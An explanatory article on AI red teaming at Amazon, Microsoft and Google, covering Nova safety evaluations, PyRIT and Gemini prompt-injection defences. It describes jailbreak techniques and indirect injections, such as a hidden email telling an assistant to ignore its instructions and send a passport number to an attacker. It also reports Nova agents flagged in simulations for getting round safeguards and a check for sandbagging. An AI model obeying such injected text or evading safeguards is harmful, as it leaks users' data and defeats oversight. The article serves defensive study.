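# Red teaming at large technology companies and the testing of AI models built by others

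## What AI red teaming is, and who tests whose model

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's consent or under agreed rules, to find faults before a real attacker does. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find undesirable behaviour and openings for misuse as well as technical flaws. Large technology companies red-team their own models before and after release. Some also red-team models that other companies trained, because they sell access to those models or build them into products. Amazon, for example, trains its own models and also offers customers models from Anthropic, Meta and others through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models.

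### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to play the attacker against classified systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how attackers might exploit AI, proposed extending the method to AI, and Microsoft formally set up its AI Red Team the same year. Few AI specialists without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest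 AI red-teaming exercise until then.

The kind of fault that red teams look for changed as the practice moved from ordinary software to AI. Faults in ordinary software are usually mistakes in code, and AI products have many of these too. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's testing, describes a video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media tool. An attacker could reach resources inside the company's network by uploading a specially made video file. The service's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

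A harmful behaviour is harder to establish. In another Microsoft operation, the testers asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary talking to a boss, without giving either person's gender. They sent each prompt of this kind 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The bias shows only in the proportions across many pictures, so no single picture can prove it, and no line of code contains it. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that when a prompt draws out a harmful answer, the testers often cannot tell how likely it is to work again, because the model's output varies from run to run. They also do not know why the prompt worked, so they cannot predict which other wordings would. People can also disagree about whether an answer is harmful, so testers need a detailed policy before they can score anything.

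Microsoft's team now also plays ordinary users, such as a person in distress who confides in a chatbot, and not only hostile ones. The team thinks harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who never asked for it than when it reaches someone who worked to get it.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and uplift studies

Companies use the term "red teaming" loosely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six publicly documented exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success, and only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour found. Readers therefore learn little when a company says only that it has red-teamed a model.

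A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. For example, a tester might run the same prompts about minority groups through two models and compare the share of toxic replies. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they cover only harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming can look for others. To test whether a language model could run scams, Microsoft's testers wrote a prompt that said no one would be harmed and included advice on persuasion. They also connected the model to speech software so that it could talk with a victim. Such findings can later become benchmark questions.

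A penetration test looks for a way into a computer system, for example by trying to read one cloud customer's files from another customer's account. The method is much the same whether or not the service runs an AI model. Amazon wrote in its submission *AI Safety Summit* (2023) that a central security team tests services this way before release. Penetration testing and AI red teaming overlap in practice. For example, an AI red team found the FFmpeg flaw, which is a typical penetration-test finding.

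An uplift study measures how much a model adds to the abilities of someone who already has other tools. Researchers might give two groups of novices the same laboratory-planning task, one with only the internet and the other with the internet and the model, and compare how far each group gets. Amazon described the same baseline in 2023, asking whether a model makes harm more likely or more severe than internet access alone would. It concluded that Titan, its model family at the time, posed no added safety risk, but gave no figures. This comparison matters when interpreting red-team results because a tester can get past every safeguard and still obtain only information available in any library.

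### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. "Safeguards" here means everything added to keep the model from giving harmful help: filters, access rules, monitoring, and refusal training, which makes the model decline certain requests.

NIST sorts handwritten jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. For example, the attacker asks the model to play a character who has no rules, or to begin its reply by agreeing, which makes a refusal less likely to follow. Others put the request in a form that the model can process but that its refusal training did not cover, such as Morse code, a less common language or base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. Attackers can also work over several turns, as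 in the Crescendo attack, which starts with harmless-looking questions and moves step by step towards the forbidden one.

A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour rather than a single task. One form is a string of characters, found by automated search, that makes a model comply with whatever request the attacker attaches it to. Some of these strings also work on models they were not developed on, so an attacker can search for one on a model that anyone may download and then try it on a commercial model.

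Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine the developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text in a single input to the model. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile instruction. In an indirect injection, an attacker plants it in a web page, document or email that the model later processes, and the user is the victim. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output and can reveal any private information in its input.

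A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. The filters Amazon described for Bedrock in 2023 combined classifiers with fixed rules and assigned each text a type of harm and a level of confidence. Someone has to set the confidence level at which a text is blocked, and a stricter setting blocks more harmless requests as well as more attacks.

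### The bare model, the model with safeguards, the finished product

The same model can pass one test and fail another, depending on how much of the surrounding system the testers include. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email.

If a tester asks a model without safeguards to write a convincing message that tricks people into giving up their passwords, and the model writes it, the tester learns what the model is capable of. Making the same request with the safeguards on tests how well they work, since the model might refuse or a classifier might block the answer. A scammer can attack the finished assistant without opening a chat with it, by sending the user an email with hidden text that tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and display a malicious link. Language models often fail to separate their operator's instructions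 from the material they are processing, so the link may well appear when the assistant summarizes the email. Testers who only typed harmful requests into the model would miss this attack.

A product can also be safer than the model inside it. A filter may stop an attack that works on the model alone, and an assistant that cannot run code cannot be made to run malicious code. Partly for these reasons, Microsoft's team often attacks whole systems. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to learn the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions. When the script ran, it extracted private user data. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red teaming still concentrates on the model, and that companies start it only after they have built something, although starting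 earlier would let testers challenge the design.

### Developer, host and deployer

Which of these tests a company can run depends on its access to the model. The developer is the company that trained the model, the host is the cloud company that offers it to customers on its platform, and the deployer is the organisation that builds it into a product or an internal process. Their access differs mostly in whether they hold the weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone who holds the weights can alter the model, while everyone else sends requests through a programming interface and reads the answers.

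| Role | Usual access | What it can test | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, versions without safeguards | The bare model, the safeguards, its own products | Training, refusals, classifiers, terms of access |
| Host | Programming interface and its own platform; weights where the developer has released them | The model as customers will reach it, and the platform around it | Platform filters, customers' access, whether to offer the model |
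| Deployer | Programming interface and its own product | The finished product, with its real data and tools | Instructions, connected data and tools, permissions, choice of model |

A developer can widen this access. Feffer and colleagues found that expert testers mostly worked through the programming interface, though developers sometimes gave them versions without safety guardrails. Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so outsiders can test a closed model without it only if the developer supplies such a version. If the weights are public, anyone with the skill can retrain the model, and NIST lists further training that removes refusals as a type of attack.

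One company can be developer, host and deployer at once. Amazon trained Titan, hosted Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 on Bedrock, and used machine learning in its shop and its Alexa assistant. As a host, it could also observe use across many customers, which no single deployer can do. It told the summit organisers in 2023 that it used its classifiers to spot recurring misuse and might share aggregated, anonymised figures with the model's developer. It said it did not store prompts and answers or pass them on.

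When a host's staff find a jailbreak in another company's closed model, the host can add a filter, suspend a customer or withdraw the model from its platform, but retraining the model is up to the developer. Amazon was in this position in June 2026, when its researchers found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Red teaming became a publicly stated corporate duty in the summer of 2023. On 21 July, as the Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), speaks of "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before release. Its opening commitment is to internal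 and external red teaming, with independent experts, for every major public release within scope. The companies were to pay particular attention to

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of tool use, including control of physical systems
- the capacity of models to copy themselves
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

They also promised to publish the results of adversarial testing and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. Amazon repeated the testing pledge in its own announcement, which called it "adversarial-style testing".

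The July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they did not require a company to test a new model that was less powerful than GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September, the administration changed the threshold in *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covers any model more powerful than the signatory's own previous best. Neither threshold addresses companies that offer customers a model trained by someone else, and the July document sets no separate task for them.

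Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. Amazon met 20 of the 30 criteria (66.7%), receiving credit for internal red teaming but not for external. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for the range of risks tested. The scorers found no evidence that Amazon tested for self-replication or tool use.

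These scores measure disclosure, and Amazon's zero for external testing is doubtful even as a measure of disclosure. Wang and colleagues note elsewhere that Amazon reports using external red teams but not what they found, and the company had already mentioned outside red-teaming vendors in its 2023 submission. A point in the company's favour may also be unreliable, since it may rest only on the company's description of its own practice. The commitments survived the change of administration, but President Biden's executive order on AI, which had included a federal definition of red teaming, did not.

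## How Amazon tests its own models

Amazon set out its release tests in its Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025 for the AI summit in Paris. It promised not to release a model with certain dangerous capabilities until it had added suitable safeguards. The framework covers only frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, that Amazon itself develops, so it does not apply to the Claude or Llama models on Bedrock. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, gave Amazon feedback as it drafted the framework. By the end of 2025, twelve companies, including Amazon, had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

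### Thresholds and release decisions

The framework deals with three dangers. A model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help someone break into computer systems, or take over AI research from people. For each danger Amazon describes a "critical capability threshold", the level of ability at which it will not release a model without further safeguards:

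- For weapons, the model gives interactive, expert-level instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon.
- For cyberattacks, the model lets a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of the field, discover new high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
- For AI research, the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

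For weapons and cyberattacks, Amazon counts only what the model adds to public research and existing tools such as internet search. The thresholds are high. A model that helped only trained chemists would stay below the weapons threshold, and a model that did most of an AI researcher's job would stay below the AI research threshold. None of the thresholds is defined by a test score, so people at Amazon have to judge whether a model's results cross one.

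Amazon first runs a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the most that a model can do, then a "safeguards evaluation" to find out whether the protections around the model are good enough. For example, Amazon could still release a model capable of guiding a novice through making a chemical weapon if filters reliably kept users from getting that guidance.

The framework lists automated benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies as the main methods. Amazon's specialists do the red teaming with vendors, specialised firms and academics. The company says it tests models during training, before release, and before any update that could make a released model meaningfully more capable.

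If a model crosses a threshold, the team that ran the evaluation tells the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon's senior leadership then reviews and approves the planned safeguards, and reviews the results of the safeguards evaluation before making what the framework calls a "go/no-go decision". The framework gives nobody outside Amazon a say in that decision, and the senior vice president who receives the report is responsible for the team that built the model.

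Amazon also promised to publish information about the evaluation when it launches a frontier model, and to revisit the framework at least once a year. An evaluation Amazon published in January 2026 still cites the framework's February 2025 version.

### Nova Premier and weapons

Amazon introduced the Nova model family in December 2024. Its largest model, Nova Premier, was the first for which the company published a full evaluation under the framework. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) covered all three dangers and concluded that the model was safe for public release. All seven authors worked in Amazon's Nova Responsible AI group. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, assessed the weapons risk, and METR reviewed the evidence on AI research. Amazon's security staff judged the cyber results without an outside reviewer.

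The weapons tests began with benchmarks. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Premier scored only two or three percentage points higher on it than Nova Pro, the earlier model used for comparison. The gap was wider on tests of laboratory procedure. Each of the 108 questions in ProtocolQA contains a procedure with a planted error, and the model has to give the correction that would make it work. Premier got 48% right and Nova Pro 34%. On BioLP-bench, where the model has to explain the error in its own words, Premier's score was more than double Nova Pro's. These gains matter because someone trying to make a weapon needs to get procedures to work as well as know the facts.

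Nemesys then wrote or selected 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer. They had only the information they needed and did not see one another's scores.

The paper describes the scoring as "blind" without further detail. Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had marked as ones a model should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues report a 61% failure rate on prompts with that mark but don't state how many there were. A total of 72 would be consistent with that rate.

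The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Their average risk score was 4.2, where lower is safer. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

This was a weaker test than the framework describes. The threshold concerns what a model adds to other resources, but nobody in the Nemesys exercise attempted the same task with only the internet, so the scores don't measure how much Premier added. The prompts also left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis was limited and exploratory, and promise more rigorous studies for later models. The high share of answers to forbidden prompts did not count against release, because the threshold concerns how much a model could help someone build a weapon, not how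 often it fails to refuse.

### Nova Premier and cyberattacks

Amazon tested its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks with quizzes on security knowledge and 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which require finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code to recover a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on the quizzes but solved no more of the challenges.

Krishna and colleagues examined how Premier approached individual challenges. In an easy one, it identified a compressed program, unpacked and ran it, and recovered the flag. In harder ones, it usually described a sound plan but stopped before producing working code. The paper suggests that safety training caused this. Premier may also have lacked the skill to finish, and the paper reports no test that would separate the two explanations. The difference matters because an attacker can use a jailbreak to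 get around safety training, but not to add skill the model lacks.

In one challenge, a content filter stopped Premier before it had written the attack. This is good evidence that the filter works, but the testers did not learn how far the model would have got without it, which is what the maximal capability evaluation is meant to measure.

Amazon's internal security teams also tested the model by hand. They tried to get it to develop malware that security software would miss, and they gave it old versions of open-source programs with flaws that had since been fixed, to see whether it could find serious flaws by itself. The teams reported that the model deflected requests or the filters intervened when conversations turned to advanced ways of evading detection. They judged the model to be below the threshold. The paper does not give the number of attempts, successes or flaws found in these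 tests.

### Nova Premier and AI research

Amazon tested whether Premier could do AI research alone using RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks in which a model edits code, runs it and tries to improve its score. In one task, Premier had to repair a language model that had a deliberately damaged component. It worked out much of the damaged model's structure from error messages, but its submission crashed during scoring. In another task, Premier had to rebuild a model using only a short list of permitted operations. Its version performed about as well as the original baseline, but Premier did not improve it further.

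Amazon also ran 100 simulations with several copies of the model. In each one, an attacking agent invented a scenario, and the copies cooperated or competed on a research goal, with access to realistic software tools. A panel of other AI models scored how safely each copy behaved, including whether it used tools unsafely or got round a safeguard.

| Share flagged for review | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
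|---|---|---|
| Individual agents | 17.4% | 32.2% |
| Scenarios | 33% | 56% |

The share of flagged agents almost doubled from one model to the next. Krishna and colleagues attribute the increase to Premier's ability to take part in more complex interactions, which gives the judges more to flag. They add that, on review, none of the behaviour crossed the framework's critical thresholds. But a model that often gets round safeguards may still fall short of the research threshold, which requires it to automate the whole work of human researchers. The framework has no threshold for how often a model misbehaves, so there was no clear way for these results to affect the release decision.

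METR read full transcripts of six RE-Bench tasks and rescored Premier's submissions by hand. Each either did not work or did clearly worse than the reference solution. METR also read the simulation logs and saw no early signs of sabotage or strategic deception. But it noticed that Amazon had left its content filters on, and recommended repeating some of the tests without them to check that the model was not "sandbagging", or performing below its real ability. The paper reports no such repeat. METR nevertheless concluded that Premier had not crossed the threshold, and thought better prompting or modest extra training was unlikely to change this.

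According to the paper's introduction, external reviewers agreed that the model was safe for public release. But METR assessed only one of three dangers, mainly using material that Amazon had selected, and Nemesys based its conclusion on 120 prompts about biology.

### Nova 2.0 Lite and the radiological finding

Amazon (2025) announced four new Nova models in December. The following month, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) published *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, an evaluation of one of these models. They wrote that the results also gave an indication for Nova Act, a browser-agent service that runs on a custom version of the same model. They promised reports on other Nova models as these became generally available, but Amazon does not appear to have published any.

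The 2026 evaluation gives benchmark scores for three models. The scores for Nova 2.0 Lite are the best from three settings, which differ in how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Benchmark | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
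| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Capture-the-flag, without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Capture-the-flag, with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to solve problems in complex laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists average 22.1% on it even with internet access, and Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite both scored higher. These results do not show that a novice could carry out the work with a model's help, but they offer little reassurance about biological risk. Amazon still treats that risk as below the threshold, based on a study with human participants.

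Nova 2.0 Lite improved on its predecessors in the capture-the-flag challenges by more than the paper's wording suggests, because the reported "7.5% performance uplift" is in percentage points. Without guidance, it solved four of the 40 challenges, while its predecessors had solved one. With guidance, it solved six instead of three. Most of the improvement came in the easier challenges, and the model still tended to fail when it had to turn an analysis into a working attack.

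The most important change since Premier was the human study of weapons risk. Nemesys tested Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants and found it below the overall CBRN threshold. But the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans for radiological weapons. Amazon responded by extending its safety filters and its monitoring for related topics.

The paper covers the study in one paragraph. It does not describe the participants' tasks, explain how the comparison group worked or give the size of the radiological effect. It also does not report a new test with the extended filters in place, or state whether Amazon added them before customers had access to the model. The finding is more credible because it was unwelcome to the company that commissioned the study, but outsiders cannot judge how close the model came to the threshold.

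In the cyber tests, Amazon's testers connected the model to Hack The Box, a training platform with realistic company networks and unpublished challenges. They first let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally had a person work alongside it. They found a marginal improvement in cloud security testing and nothing that would let a moderately skilled attacker find new high-value flaws. The paper also describes the cyber threshold as helping a "non-expert", but the framework refers to a moderately skilled person. These thresholds differ because a model might help a trained attacker a great deal and still be too hard for a beginner to use.

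METR again agreed that the model was below the research threshold, based mainly on RE-Bench transcripts and benchmark scores from Amazon. This time Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out severe "under-elicitation", where testers underrate a model because they don't draw out its full ability. METR also received information that put an upper limit on the time between Amazon's internal use of the model and its public release. This delay matters because the framework's promise concerns public deployment, but a model that can speed up AI research could do so inside the company before release.

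Amazon lists multi-agent stress tests among its methods but reports no results from them for Nova 2.0 Lite. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the share of flagged behaviour, which almost doubled from Nova Pro to Nova Premier, rose again.

### Testing during training

Amazon also worked with Chatterbox Labs, a testing company that is now part of Red Hat, to test the Nova 2 models while they were still being trained. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, a conference poster by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, describes the arrangement. Two of the four authors work for Amazon and two for Chatterbox Labs, whose software they used, so both companies had an interest in a favourable account.

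A testing team with members from Amazon and Chatterbox worked separately from the team that trained the models. Chatterbox's software ran inside Amazon's network, so the testers could attack each new version soon after it became available internally. The training team received general findings, such as the model's overall performance and a description of the jailbreak techniques. Neither the training team nor the Amazon members of the testing team saw the test prompts.

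Withholding the prompts keeps the test useful for the next version. If trainers had the exact wording of a successful attack, they could teach the model to refuse that wording, and its score would rise even if a slightly different attack still worked. If they know only that role-play attacks succeed, they have to write their own examples and teach the model to resist such attacks more generally.

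The repeated tests showed that safety did not improve steadily. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produced output the safeguards should have prevented. An intermediate version had a slightly lower rate than a later version that was better at programming. Dupuy and colleagues explain that adding more safety data did not always strengthen the model's defences, partly because the trainers also had to keep it from refusing harmless requests. Two late versions were weak against different techniques, a change that could not be seen from their average rates, which were similar.

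The testers also combined techniques, such as two kinds of disguise in the same request, and some combinations raised the attack success rate. Combining techniques also makes the test much larger, because ten techniques can form 45 pairs. A model that resists each technique alone may still fail against some pairs.

An automated judge decided whether each answer broke the rules. As the models and their answers changed, the judge began to need corrections for certain kinds of response, so the team updated it to keep its accuracy above 95%. Otherwise, the judge's mistakes could have changed the measured success rate even if the model's safety had not changed.

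Nova's performance also improved on separate internal tests. Dupuy and colleagues do not credit all of the improvement to the Chatterbox findings, and they do not describe a comparison version trained without those findings. The poster therefore supports frequent testing with hidden prompts, but it does not show how much safer the arrangement made the models.

### Red teams, students and bug hunters

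Amazon says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it red-teams its frontier models by hand, with automated tools and through third parties. The tests cover safety, security, privacy, fairness and truthfulness. A central Responsible AI Governance team coordinates policy across the company, and Responsible AI teams in different parts of Amazon set requirements for the people who build products and check their progress. Nova Responsible AI, the group behind both evaluations, appears from its name to belong to the organisation that develops the models. The group does not state in either evaluation how many Amazon employees attacked the models or how long they spent on it.

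Amazon also runs a contest for universities. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* describes how five teams build automated red-teaming bots and five build AI coding assistants meant to resist them. The bots try to get past the assistants' safety training over several turns of conversation. Amazon gives the teams a coding model, as well as labelled data for improving their systems between rounds. The contest produces new methods of attack and defence, but the students' assistants are not Amazon's products, so a successful attack does not by itself reveal a fault in a released Nova model.

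Amazon runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report faults in its products. In late 2025 it announced a private bounty that invites professional security researchers and university experts to test selected AI models and applications, including Nova. Amazon said that its existing public programme had produced more than 30 confirmed findings in its AI applications and paid over $55,000 for them, or roughly $1,800 each. CyberScoop pointed out that Amazon chooses who may join the private programme and so keeps influence over who examines its technology. Inviting researchers can give trusted people closer access, but it also lets the company leave out those whose findings it might not welcome.

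### Findings that could stop a release

Neither Nova evaluation describes a release that Amazon stopped or delayed because of a red-team finding, though Amazon may still have done so. Under the framework, it publishes its evaluations in connection with a launch, so a model that failed and never launched would not trigger a report. The published evaluations therefore cannot show how often Amazon has rejected a model, although they can show why it approved one.

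Amazon has since moved away from the models in these evaluations. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reported, citing Business Insider, that the company began winding down most of the Nova line, including Premier, in the summer of 2026. Existing customers could keep using the models, but Amazon stopped developing them. According to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*, the company had also laid off staff in its artificial general intelligence division and shifted resources to its Frontier Model Research group.

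That group's first model, Ergo, followed on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two leading closed models of the previous generation, on a private set of tasks from Amazon's own businesses. Customers can use Ergo through Bedrock or download its weights and run it on their own machines (Business Standard, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*). The licence lets them modify and redistribute the model, subject to an acceptable use policy.

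Testing before release is more important for a model with open weights. After the radiological finding in Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon could extend the filters and monitoring on its own service. It cannot do this for a copy of Ergo on someone else's computer, or recall copies that people have already downloaded. A capability evaluation of such a model would therefore have to cover what it can do without Amazon's filters and after someone has trained it further to remove its refusals.

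## How Microsoft, Google and other large companies organise red teaming

Microsoft's AI Red Team is a central group that attacks products developed by other teams in the company. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew lessons from 80 of its operations, which covered 100 products from 2021 onwards. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. So about three quarters were built around a model, whereas Amazon's published Nova evaluations mainly cover the models themselves.

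### How the AI Red Team scopes a case

The team describes each operation by the system, the actor the testers play, their techniques, the weakness that lets an attack succeed, and the impact. In one case, the system was a model that answers questions about pictures, and the actor was a user who wanted help with something illegal. The model usually refused typed requests but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on the picture itself. The weakness was that safety training had prepared the model less well for instructions in pictures than for typed ones.

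The same terms also apply to tests in which the testers play ordinary users. When they play a distressed person who confides in a chatbot, the weakness is again in the safety training, and the impact is possible harm to that person's mental health.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with what a system can do and where people will use it. A model that cannot read base64 cannot follow an instruction written in it, so testers can skip that attack. The setting also affects how much a fault matters, since a mistake in a summary of patient records can do more damage than one in a short story. Simple attacks often work. For example, an attacker can write text on a picture without knowing how the model works internally. The team hopes that repeated rounds of attack and repair will make attacks cost more than they are worth, though it does not expect to make any system completely safe.

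### The AI Red Team in 2026

The team's workload has grown quickly. DIGIT reported 67 operations in 2024, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 100 in 2025. The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with a total of 80 since 2021, unless most of those operations took place in 2024 or the team changed how it counts them.

Most Microsoft releases probably never go through the AI Red Team, which the company reserves for new, high-impact technology and risks. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. The team carried out about 100 operations in a different twelve-month period. One operation can cover several products, but 100 or so could have reached only a small share of those releases. For a typical release, employees answer a few factual questions about the product, and software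 uses the answers to select the requirements the product must meet. Product teams carry out their own risk assessments, and central teams also run standard tests on high-impact systems.

Copilot Cowork went through a closer "Sensitive Use" review, which Microsoft requires for AI that could seriously affect people's safety, rights or opportunities. Cowork qualified because it is an agent, an AI system that takes actions for its user, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. The reviewers and the AI Red Team identified the main risks, including jailbreaks and hostile instructions hidden in material that Cowork reads. The team developing Cowork then ran the evaluations.

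Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance", but gives no success rate and does not say what it compared Cowork with. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. That exception may weaken the protection, because a user who approves a series of emails at the start might not notice that a hidden instruction has altered one of them. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

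Microsoft describes the tests of MAI-Image-1, an image generator it trained itself, in more detail. The testers first used the model without filters and got it to produce some harmful pictures. They then switched on the filters, tried a set of hostile prompts and added detectors where the results suggested gaps. After running a public benchmark, they examined child safety separately. A request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children even though the user had not mentioned any. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

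For the next version, MAI-Image-2, staff checked more than 2,000 pictures by hand. Microsoft says very few were potentially harmful and that the filters blocked all sexualised content involving children. It describes how the testing was done but gives no count of the harmful pictures from either version, so readers cannot check the conclusion that the risk was low.

The head of the AI Red Team wrote in SC Media that its members speak 17 languages and include specialists in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology. Their language skills help them test jailbreaks in less common languages. The team has also begun to study memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets an assistant to store false information that affects later conversations.

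### What PyRIT automates

Manual testing could not keep up with the number of new products, so Microsoft's AI Red Team built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, and the company made it freely available in February 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). ITPro's *Microsoft wants customers to start red teaming generative AI systems* lists PyRIT's five parts as targets, datasets, attack strategies, a scoring engine and memory.

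Suppose a tester wants to know whether a shop's chatbot will help write fraudulent emails. The target is the connection to the chatbot, and the dataset contains the opening requests. An attack strategy changes each request, for example by encoding it in base64, or continues the attempt over several turns. The scoring engine scores the answers. The memory stores the whole exchange, so the tester can examine an attack that nearly worked and try a variation.

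Microsoft also offers its customers the *AI Red Teaming Agent*, a hosted service based on PyRIT. The service supplies opening prompts for each type of risk and applies PyRIT's strategies to them, because a model's safeguards may easily catch a direct request. Customers can schedule further attacks after they deploy a product. In November 2025, Microsoft extended the service to agents in a public preview (Microsoft, 2025). Another Microsoft tool, RAMPART, turns red-team findings into repeatable tests, according to SecurityBrief. A company can then check each new version for faults that people found in earlier ones.

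PyRIT makes it easier to try many versions of an attack, but people still have to decide which harms to look for. In the trampoline case, somebody had to realise that a harmless request could become a child-safety problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues also want people to judge cases that depend on specialist knowledge, culture or a user's emotional state.

### Google's continuous attacks on Gemini

Google introduced an AI Red Team in 2023 to carry out complex technical attacks on AI systems, SecurityWeek reported. The company has published much more detail about its automated attacks on Gemini, its main family of models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of attacks that runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Everyone who wrote the paper worked at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.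 DeepMind staff found the first successful attacks by hand, but new versions of Gemini appeared too quickly for manual testing, and the same attack did not work every time.

In a typical test, a user mentions a passport number and later in the same conversation asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. The email is from an attacker and instructs Gemini to send the number to the attacker's address. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the function that sends email, with the correct address and passport number, rather than just writing out the command as text.

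The attacker does not know the passport number or the rest of the conversation, so the same hidden text has to work on many users. For each scenario, Shi and colleagues created 2,000 prompts with invented conversations and private data. They used some of these to develop the attacks and others to measure success. Each attempt scores 1 if the data reaches the attacker and 0 if not, and the attacker looks for the text with the highest average score. The reported attack success rate is the average score of the best text the attack found.

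The testers used three methods to find such texts:

- In the actor-critic attack, one model writes a hidden instruction and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the function call.
- Beam search starts with a plain request for the data, adds random fragments of text and keeps those that raise this probability.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses only Gemini's visible output. It measures how many changes would turn that output into the desired function call, then develops the most promising attempts further.

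Against Gemini 2.0 without added defences, at least one of these methods succeeded more than 70% of the time in every scenario. Developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences. They compared attacks developed on the undefended model with adaptive attacks, which they developed with the defence in place. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. They did worse in the other eight, perhaps because the defence made it harder to tell which changes were helping. One defence, which blocked statistically unusual text, could catch the random fragments from beam search. But the other two methods produce ordinary sentences, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

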